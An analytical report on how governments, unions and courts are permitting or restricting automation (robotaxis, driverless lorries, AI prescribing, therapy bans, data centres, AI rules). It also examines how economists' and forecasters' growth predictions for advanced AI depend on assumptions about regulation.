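### Driverless taxis

Twenty-six American states allowed companies to run fully driverless vehicles on public roads as of April 2026, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026). The largest operator, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

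The table shows Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, as reported in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), and adds two cities that have no service.

| City | Waymo cars carrying passengers, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 |
| Austin | More than 300 |
| Atlanta and Miami | More than 200 each |
| Denver, San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa | Dozens each |
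| Minneapolis | None (tests with a person at the wheel) |
| New York City | None (eight test cars until March 2026) |

Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). California has a little over half of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere are equally busy, the whole fleet makes about 2.7 million trips a month. Herger's guess of about 4 million, which assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco area alone, therefore looks too high. Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California.

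New York has so far refused to allow commercial robotaxis. State law requires drivers to keep one hand on the wheel, and companies can get an exemption only for testing, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis in smaller cities outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support, including in the legislature, according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026) reports that transit workers and rideshare drivers had objected.

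Zipper (2026) writes in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that New York City's own robotaxi pilot expired on 31 March and that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has shown no eagerness to revive it. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's defeat to the mayor, the unions and the taxi lobby.

Minneapolis came close to refusing driverless taxis by requiring a human safety monitor in each one. The city council passed the rules, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them as a back-door ban. In October the council fell two votes short of the nine it needed to override the veto, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters promised to try again, and neighbouring St Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible rules.

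Frey's description is fair on cost, because the company would in effect pay for both a driver and the technology that replaces one. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*, reported that the proposal set monitors' pay at no less than a minimum wage. At $16 an hour, monitoring a taxi for 16 hours a day would cost about $93,000 a year.

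The council members cited both safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Waymo, which has an interest in the result, calculates that its cars prevented at least 841 injuries over 270 million miles compared with human drivers, or about three per million miles. The cars' accident record should matter a great deal if safety is the main concern, but even a perfect record would not address the drivers' expected loss of work.

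Safety regulators elsewhere have mostly reacted to particular accidents. In 2023 California suspended the licence of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of Cruise's cars struck and badly injured a pedestrian, according to Tech.co's *Which States Are Self-Driving Trucks Legal in?* (2025). Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Regulators treated Waymo more gently in January 2026, when federal investigators began examining how its cars had behaved near stopped school buses in Austin. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo had already changed its software, and it continued to expand.

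Liability rules are the least restrictive. The laws of 38 states specify what liability cover a company needs to test or operate an autonomous vehicle (Smith, 2026, *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*). Many accept self-insurance or a deposit. These requirements add to the cost of each car, but a company can afford them if driverless taxis save enough money.

Other countries are also opening to robotaxis. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that Waymo is preparing services in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and six European countries, and plans to start in Europe with London and Munich. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in late 2025, a number comparable to Waymo's.

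### Lorries and docks

Freight matters more to explosive growth than taxis do, because factories depend on it. Texas has allowed driverless lorries for years, while California banned even tests of autonomous vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds, so the developers Aurora and Kodiak concentrated their work in Texas. Aurora began a driverless service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 and later added routes such as Fort Worth to Phoenix, according to *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (铅笔如有神助, 2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report.

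Within weeks of launching its driverless lorries, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat. The law did not require this, but the lorry's manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for it. Counting the people in Aurora's cabs that summer would therefore overstate how much of the job the law reserved for humans.

California lifted its ban on self-driving lorries on 28 April 2026 and issued its first permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, in August, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the lorries may use streets with limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between destinations. By September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles on these terms, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). The new regulations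 also let companies apply for permits to deploy driverless lorries commercially, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American lorry drivers, asked a court to repeal California's regulations on self-driving lorries days before the state issued the permits. The union argues that the state's motor vehicle department failed to study the economic effects properly or to weigh the danger to other road users. It also claims that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Such a procedural case could delay driverless lorries by years even if the union has no legal right to the jobs.

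Congress could set rules for autonomous commercial vehicles in every state. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill with the first federal framework for these vehicles. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill would require manufacturers to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also extend existing limits on state safety rules for commercial vehicles to driverless ones. The bill had not reached the full House by mid-June.

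Under the bill, a person would still have to ride in vehicles that carry hazardous loads requiring warning placards or that mainly carry children. Remote drivers would need commercial licences and have to work in the United States. A new committee would recommend how many vehicles one person may oversee. That number could matter more than anything else in the bill, because the same workforce could move fifty times as much freight if each remote worker may oversee 50 lorries, but only twice as much if the limit is two.

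Union power is most visible at American ports. About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 they ratified a contract that lasts until September 2030. It raises wages by 62% over six years and prohibits fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce semi-automated cranes but must add union jobs when they do. Both sides acknowledged that the dispute was about jobs. Donald Trump supported the dockworkers shortly before taking office, arguing that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers. His administration has since tried to remove state limits on AI.

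The contract binds employers as firmly as many laws would, without a legislative vote. Automated terminals already operate in Los Angeles, Long Beach, Rotterdam and Qingdao, so the technology exists, but it is less clear how much the East Coast loses by refusing it. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2018 that automated ports had lower operating costs but were less productive than conventional ones. If that is still true, the contract preserves jobs at a modest cost for now, and the cost will rise as the machines improve.

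### Prescriptions, therapy and insurance

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do a doctor's work. Since January 2026 it has allowed one company's system to renew prescriptions for common medicines, now nearly 200 of them. On 5 October it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

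Physicians' control over the Nolla system loosens in stages:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Review every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Check a sample each week |

After the first hundred patients, patients no longer wait for a doctor, but doctors still read every case. The large saving in labour comes only after the five-hundredth patient, when doctors read just a weekly sample. If that sample is one prescription in 20, a physician can supervise twenty times as many patients as before. If it is a fixed number, such as 50 a week, the physician's work stops growing with the number of patients, and prescribing for acne is no longer a bottleneck.

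The pilot resembles the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, since a wrong acne cream does little damage and each stage provides evidence for the next. It is weaker evidence that Utah would let AI treat cancer. The pilot also provides little evidence about rare errors, because a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of not appearing among 500 acne patients.

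In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada had passed a similar law a few months earlier. Both states acted after reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice to vulnerable people, and professional associations supported the Illinois law. Concern for safety and a wish to protect the occupation would both favor such a law, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Utah instead regulates mental-health chatbots, for example by requiring companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine.

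The bans are also easy to avoid. Someone in Chicago can still discuss a divorce with a general-purpose chatbot that isn't advertised as a therapist.

Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse or reduce insurance cover on the ground that a treatment is medically unnecessary. Software can still approve requests, so an insurer that approves 90% of them and can automate all of those approvals needs people to decide only the other 10%. Texas and Arizona have since restricted automated refusals too. These laws protect patients from wrongful refusals and cost insurers far less than requiring a person to decide every request would.

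Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics and a former member of the European Parliament, expects far more resistance once AI can work without supervision. He told Epoch AI that lawyers would get their bar association to make it illegal to sell a house without a lawyer's signature, and that doctors would turn to their own associations. The Illinois law fits that prediction, but the Utah pilot so far does not.

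Permitting automation may at first benefit patients more than it raises measured output. In Garicano's example, AI makes medical and legal services free. People are better off, but spending on those services disappears from the statistics, and measured output may fall until the doctors and lawyers find other work.

### Dismissing workers because of AI

A government can also allow automation but make it expensive to dismiss the workers it replaces. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a worker who had collected map data by hand since 2009 and lost the job when the company automated the work. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful. Chinese employers can end a contract if circumstances beyond their control change fundamentally, but the panel reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own choice. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in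 a case that became public in spring 2026, in which a technology company had dismissed a worker for refusing a lower-paid post.

Neither decision prohibits automation. Chinese law generally entitles a dismissed worker to a month's pay for each year of service, and to double that if the dismissal is unlawful. Unlawfully dismissing a worker with 15 years' service would therefore cost 30 months' pay. If the software costs a fifth as much as the worker, the company would recover that money in a little over three years. The company pays this only once per dismissed worker, and new companies that never hire anyone avoid it. The rule could slow automation in old firms for a few years, but it does not set a lasting limit the way requiring a licensed doctor's signature does.

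Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, including to replace them with AI. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, but the question does not protect anyone's job.

### Permission to build

Opposition to data centres is mostly about electricity, water and noise rather than safety, jobs or liability. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and for several years the country's grid operator offered them almost no new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again if developers supply enough generation or storage to match their demand.

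Singapore paused new data centres in 2019. Companies built them across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead, where capacity grew from almost nothing to hundreds of megawatts. Singapore began accepting a limited number of projects again in 2022. Customers there can use a data centre in Johor almost as easily as one at home, so the pause mainly moved investment to Malaysia. Davidson's argument about a single permissive country applies best to this kind of competition.

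In the United States, the federal government is promoting data centre construction while some local authorities resist it. A presidential order of July 2025 told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land, but counties and towns make most land-use decisions. Data Center Watch, a research project, found that by March 2025 local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Large technology companies were still investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so opponents had slowed construction in some places without stopping it nationally. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause large data centres statewide, but the governor vetoed the bill.

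The British government has promised data centres in AI Growth Zones faster planning decisions and better access to power. It announced the first zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025. A zone can shorten the wait for planning permission, but getting electricity often takes longer than getting permission.

### Rules on developing AI

Formal limits on AI development remain light. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord is intended to improve safety and is a small step towards tighter control,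 but auditing a company's procedures does not limit how much computing it uses or what jobs its models do.

The Trump administration wants states to restrict AI less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that keep them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the outcome depends on judges and Congress.

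The pressure has had some effect even without a federal statute. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, postponed it to June 2026, and then considered a rewrite that would no longer require companies using AI to assess its impact and manage its risks. Companies would still have to tell people when they use automated systems in important decisions about them. MultiState links the wider slowdown in state regulation to White House pressure and legal challenges, and notes that Connecticut also scaled back its plans. But in Colorado, industry complaints and doubts among the law's supporters began before the White House intervened.

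A narrower federal override has made some progress for cars. In February 2026 a House committee voted 12–11 for the Self Drive Act, which would limit what states and cities can require of autonomous vehicles (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). One of its sponsors withdrew her support and voted against it but still expected a bipartisan agreement.

Even a general ban on state AI laws might leave most tasks reserved for licensed people. The ban would most obviously apply to laws that mention AI, such as Illinois's therapy law. But the much older rule that only licensed people may practise medicine doesn't mention AI, and Congress would probably have to override it separately. The argument over federal power therefore matters less to automation than its prominence suggests, except in transport.

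China is moving towards more formal control. Its economic planning agency announced plans on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These plans do not yet impose new rules on companies. The government evidently considers close supervision compatible with using AI throughout the economy, since a programme of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030.

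Britain has so far regulated the use of AI, mainly through existing regulators, but not its development. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI but had not yet done so. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a Manchester Compact in 2027 that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

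The compact could affect growth a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what human control means. Requiring an off-switch would barely slow growth, but requiring a person to approve every important decision would create bottlenecks in every country that signed. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so even Britain may have no binding version for some time. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that Britain has less influence over AI companies than the United States, and a smaller market than the EU or China.

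### How far permission spreads

The table classifies these rules and plans as they stood in the second half of 2026, or at the latest date given above.

| Rule or plan | Main motive | Binding? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in permissive states | Safety, liability | Yes | Loosening |
| New York's limits on driverless taxis | Jobs, safety | Yes | No change after a failed attempt to loosen |
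| Human monitors in Minneapolis taxis | Jobs, safety | No (vetoed) | Undecided |
| California's rules for heavy lorries | Safety | Yes (under challenge in court) | Loosening |
| Federal framework for lorries | Safety | No | Mostly loosening |
| East and Gulf Coast dock contract | Jobs | Yes, until 2030 | Slightly tighter than before |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Safety | Yes | Loosening in stages |
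| Therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada | Safety, jobs | Yes | Tightening |
| Human review of insurance refusals | Patient protection | Yes | Tightening |
| Chinese decisions on dismissals | Jobs | Yes, in each case | Tightening |
| Limits on data centres | Electricity, water | Varies by place | Mixed |
| White House Accord | Safety | No (voluntary) | Slight tightening |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Growth, uniform rules | Partly | Loosening |
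| Chinese AI legislation | Safety | Not yet | Tightening |
| Manchester Compact | Human control | No | Tightening |

For every task in this section that a government or union has reserved for people, machines legally do the same work somewhere else. That supports the first half of Davidson's claim, that at least one place will allow automation. Other places have often followed. Waymo operated in ten cities in June and fourteen in September, and California has begun to allow what Texas allowed years before.

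It is harder to know why some governments followed others in giving permission. California's regulators proposed their new rules for driverless lorries in April 2025, before Aurora's driverless service in Texas had begun, so they can't have been copying its success. They may have wanted the companies back, or they may have become more confident in the technology. Singapore is a clearer case of a government that refused, watched a neighbour gain and then partly relented, but the industry involved could move. Local services such as driverless taxis can't relocate, and they have still opened in more than a dozen cities without that pressure, so competition between places helps permission to spread but isn't necessary.

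Elected executives have been more willing than legislators to permit automation. Tech.co reports that California's governor in 2023 and Colorado's in 2025 vetoed bills that would have required a human in driverless lorries, and the vetoes in Minneapolis and Maine follow the same pattern. New York's governor proposed driverless taxis, but the legislature would not support them. One possible reason is that a taxi union can influence a few council members more easily than a mayor who needs votes from the whole city. But New York City's mayor is an exception, and five or six cases from one country are a small sample. Permission that depends on a veto is also fragile, since two more votes in Minneapolis would have produced the opposite result.

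The stated reason for a restriction may help predict how long it will last. Regulators who worry about safety can loosen the rules as AI systems accumulate safe miles or correct prescriptions, as Utah's timetable assumes. Safety records don't address dockworkers' worry about losing their jobs, and better automated cranes increase that threat. Rules that protect jobs are therefore likely to outlast rules that protect the public, unless someone compensates the workers or the cost of refusing automation becomes much larger.

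No jurisdiction described here permits everything. Texas lets a lorry drive itself from Laredo to Dallas, but the dockworkers' contract keeps fully automated equipment out of the port of Houston, and Texas insurers cannot leave refusals to software. California has more driverless taxis than any other state but stricter rules for lorries than Texas. Explosive growth would need one economy to permit a whole set of tasks at once, and variation among jurisdictions makes that much less likely than it makes each task being permitted somewhere. Suppose growth depends on ten tasks and each of 50 states has an even chance of permitting each one, independently of the others. Some state will almost certainly permit any particular task, but the chance that at least one state permits all ten is only about 5%. If the chance for each task is 90%, at least one state is practically certain to permit all ten.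 A real economy can also buy from elsewhere some of what it forbids at home, so it may not need to permit every task itself.

These observations cover a small part of the economy. Trucking produces about 1% of American output and taxis much less, and Waymo's 4,000 cars are about one in 70,000 of the country's vehicles. A list of contested rules also makes governments look more restrictive than they are, because disputes attract more attention than automation that governments simply allow. Companies have automated a good deal of programming, translation and customer service without asking any government.

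Most of the rules are less than two years old, and almost nobody has yet lost a job to the machines they regulate. Councillors in Minneapolis were voting on self-driving cars before any had carried a paying passenger there. If Waymo had 200,000 cars and hundreds of thousands of lorry drivers were losing work, many more voters would oppose automation, but customers used to cheap rides would also have more reason to resist a ban.

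## What forecasters assume about governments

Anyone who forecasts economic growth with advanced AI has to make an assumption, stated or not, about what governments will allow. Published forecasts range from almost no change in growth to about even odds of explosive growth this century. Forecasters differ partly because they have different expectations about the technology and partly because they have different expectations about the law, but few have said how much each affects their estimate.

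### A survey of economists and AI experts

The most detailed expert forecasts come from a survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at policy research organisations.

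Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the questions, so their answers reflect more thought than most survey answers do. But only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented economists, the growth forecasts changed only slightly.

The survey described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if a machine could do the task as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost. The table shows the average probability the economists gave each level and their median forecasts of yearly growth in the United States.

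| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all such jobs that take up to five days; taxis that can drive anywhere a person can | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Outperform every freelance programmer, shorten years of research to months or days, do every factory task | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
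| All possibilities together | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% in 2045–49, the public 4.5% and superforecasters 4.0%. The survey's headline figure for this scenario is about 4%, the median for economists and AI experts combined. The American economy grew at roughly that rate between 1951 and 1973.

In the economists' rapid scenario, the American economy would be 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast. An economy growing 30% a year gains that much in about ten months. Karger and colleagues note that no group forecast anything close to the tenfold acceleration that Davidson examined.

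In the survey's rapid scenario, the median economist saw only a 10% chance that growth in 2045–49 would exceed 7%. The survey had no question about the probability of explosive growth, but explosive growth of 30% must be less likely still. AI experts were much more divided, and a quarter of them gave 10% or more as their central growth forecast for the same scenario and period.

These forecasts cover only two five-year periods, so a boom that began in 2032 and ended in 2044 would not appear in them. One economist wrote that growth in 2045–49 would be much lower if companies had finished adopting AI by then. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently next to each question, and Karger and colleagues suspect that this may have kept the forecasts too close to those rates.

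### Where governments enter the answers

The survey did not tell respondents which government policies to assume. According to its instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, but regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep companies from using it for all the tasks it could perform. Each respondent therefore had to guess what governments would do, but did not have to report the guess.

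The 3.5% is therefore the growth rate economists expect from very capable AI under the governments they expect to have. It does not measure how fast they think the economy would grow if governments allowed machines to do everything. Asking economists for two forecasts, one with today's licensing laws and one without them, would have distinguished these growth rates.

The economists' most common written reason for expecting modest growth was that companies would adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they had adopted electricity and personal computers. Others cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that several economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

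Regulation appears in the growth forecasts, though it is not among the most frequent themes. One economist expected little change by 2030 because power plants and robots take time to build and "regulatory hurdles will slow progress down".

Karger and colleagues print nine longer explanations of growth forecasts. In two of them, economists whose forecasts for 2025–29 were among the highest, at 4% and 3.5%, said they expected regulation to slow AI. The first thought regulation would slow the most disruptive changes, and put the upper limit on sustainable growth at around 20% a year. The second said the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected companies to need time to overcome regulatory burdens as well. Software selected the nine explanations for quality, so they are not a representative sample, but they show that an economist can expect regulation to slow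 AI and still forecast faster growth than most colleagues.

One respondent, an economist, expected many people to still be working in 2050 if AI progress was slow or moderate, partly because regulation would protect their jobs and partly because customers would prefer humans in roles such as doctor. Even if progress was rapid, the economist expected society to keep people in politics and in parts of teaching and medicine.

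The same economist assumed that no American government could tolerate unemployment above 15% to 20%, and concluded that the government would start paying people an income whether or not they worked. Another forecaster could accept the same limit and predict a ban on automation instead. Growth would continue with the payments but might stop under a ban, so two people who agree about AI and voters could still give very different growth forecasts.

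The survey also asked how six policies would affect growth. None of them would ban automation or lift a ban on it, but two come close to the question of permission:

- A "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend about $120 billion a year on AI and speed up permits for chip factories, data centres and power supplies. The median economist expected it to add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth up to 2030.
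- A tax on the electricity that large AI operators use would add $50 per megawatt-hour to an average price of about $133. The median economist expected it to have no effect on growth.

The first estimate combines easier permits with a lot of money, so it does not isolate the effect of permission. The second concerns a moderate rise in one cost. Neither shows what economists would expect if a law required a human driver in every lorry.

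### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in forecasts by source. In economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, 79% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, 16% from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

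Setting aside individual uncertainty, about 98% of the disagreement was about AI's effects rather than its progress. The pattern was similar for 2045–49 and for the other groups.

This result depends partly on how little the economists expected even rapid AI progress to change growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, an economist at 20% will expect only 0.13 points more growth than one at 7%. If it added 27 points, enough to make growth explosive, the same difference in probability would change expected growth by about 3.5 points. Because few of the surveyed economists expect explosive growth, Davidson and a sceptic could disagree for a different reason than these economists do.

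Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. The scenarios stop in 2030, and one economist wrote that the state of AI in that year has little bearing on its state in 2050. Two respondents who imagine the same AI in 2030 can therefore expect very different AI in 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have pictured different abilities within the same scenario, but they think this had little effect because the written explanations were fairly consistent.

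Disagreement about the effects of AI includes disagreement about regulation, the speed of adoption, and how easily machines can replace workers. The survey does not separate these factors, so governments could matter a great deal, but the results do not show that they do.

A second panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as much as in the main survey, but did not expect much higher growth, forecasting 2.5% up to 2030. Economists might answer this way because they believe adoption or regulation determines how fast the economy grows, or because they stay close to past growth rates out of habit.

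### Published probabilities of explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 study gives two probabilities of explosive growth by 2100. The figure in the main report, above 10%, is a lower bound. Davidson argues that economic theory and history do not justify more than 90% confidence in ordinary growth. The figure in an appendix, about 30%, is his rough best guess.

Both figures already allow for the possibility that governments refuse permission, since regulation is among the bottlenecks that Davidson considers. His estimate would therefore be higher than 30% if he assumed that every government gave permission.

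Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and call regulation "unlikely" to prevent it. They don't give a probability for "unlikely", but the overall odds depend on it. Suppose it means a 20% chance that regulation blocks growth that would otherwise become explosive. Their even odds then imply about a 63% chance of explosive growth if governments allowed everything. Someone who accepted the rest of their case but put the chance of blocking at 60% would get 25% overall.

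In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in June 2023, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, use a lower threshold. They call growth explosive if it stays at least ten times the past century's average for a decade or more, which means about 20% a year for output per person. If AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

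Besiroglu also thought it about 80% likely that AI would match human abilities this century. Multiplying 80% by 65% gives 52%, close to the even odds in the paper with Erdil. Using the same 80% probability, Clancy's overall figure would be between 8% and 16%. It would be lower for growth of 30%, because Clancy thought explosive growth, if it came, would probably be near the 20% threshold.

Low growth forecasts don't always assume restrictive governments. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. His main reason is that most of the tasks AI can affect are either worth little or too hard to automate reliably. Repealing every licensing law would change this estimate only slightly, but more capable AI could change it a great deal.

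### Why institutions might slow growth, and the replies

Clancy predicts that "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow the spread of AI, and many of them are legal requirements. In the United States, a carmaker usually has to sell through a dealer, a builder needs planning permission and environmental reviews, and a drug company has to run clinical trials. Doctors, accountants, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Clancy expects governments to update these rules for a world with advanced AI, but only as fast as democratic politics allows.

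Besiroglu agrees that regulation will probably keep AI out of some services, including law and medicine, and that it has arguably slowed nuclear energy. But Besiroglu argues, as in the paper with Erdil, that the potential gains create strong incentives to remove or evade the rules, and that as training gets cheaper, limiting AI development effectively would soon require surveillance on a possibly unprecedented scale.

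Besiroglu also replies that once machines do most work, workers lose much of their bargaining power, and their rulers could use AI to suppress protests. The people who profit from AI might then write the rules. In this case, growth would continue because opponents of automation could no longer stop it.

Clancy answers that several of these replies assume AI is already very powerful. If small obstacles such as limited data, scarce materials and slow experiments hold growth to 5% a year, governments will never have to give up 30% growth to keep their rules, and pressure to change them will stay weak. The argument is weaker if one country overcomes these obstacles first, because the others could then see what they were giving up.

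The two also disagree about research that has to wait for results, such as drug trials. Besiroglu suggests that companies could run many experiments at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. That would help a rocket company, which could launch ten designs in the time it now takes to test one. But a drug company would need the regulator's agreement to submit a computer's prediction of toxicity in place of a trial, so part of Besiroglu's answer to the technical objection depends on what regulators allow.

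Neither side gives a probability for regulation alone. Clancy says that no single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but that many together might. Besiroglu concludes that too much is unknown to be confident about regulation either way, which is more cautious than the "unlikely" in his paper with Erdil from the same year. The gap between 15% and 65% therefore mostly reflects disagreement about many obstacles together, and settling the question of regulation would close only part of it.

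The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023) that housing, energy, transport and health care, which make up much of the economy, are limited more by rules and physical constraints than by a shortage of intelligence. If so, cheaper intelligence would do little for these sectors.

As in the task models, the objection is strongest for what factories need, which in this case is energy and transport. It is weaker for final services such as health care. It is also weaker for housing, because an economy could add a billion machine workers without building homes for them.

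In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects, because both change more slowly than the technology. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

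Besiroglu answered a similar point in 2023 by arguing that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced companies to reorganise around them. An AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks with far fewer changes. This reply is good if such an AI exists, but the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe would leave open-ended tasks to people for longer.

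Competition can push firms to abandon slow habits, but it does not free them from a law that binds every competitor. Forecasters who expect habit to keep growth slow therefore have to explain why faster rivals would not take over, while those who expect law to do so need a reason to think that legislatures will keep the law in place.

### What past forecasting errors show

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly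 too optimistic.

Forecasts for 2025 had been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

The errors are a good reason to give rapid AI progress a higher probability. But by the economists' own estimates, even certainty about the rapid scenario would raise their growth forecast for 2045–49 from 2.5% to only 3.5%. For growth to reach 30%, they would also have to be wrong about how the economy and governments respond, and a mathematics test provides no evidence about that.

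AI can solve mathematics problems without government permission. Revenue is more relevant evidence because it shows that customers are using AI, but it comes largely from uses that governments already allow, such as programming. It also doesn't show whether AI has replaced workers. A hospital that buys software to draft reports for its radiologists to sign may pay the developer as much as one that has dismissed its radiologists.

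AI companies' revenue is also small compared with the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of American output, so these companies could earn twice what forecasters expected without much effect on national growth.

A forecaster who underestimated how quickly machines would improve may have overestimated how quickly legislators would approve them, because slow progress seemed to put little at stake. If machines can threaten millions of jobs sooner than expected, opposition may come sooner too.

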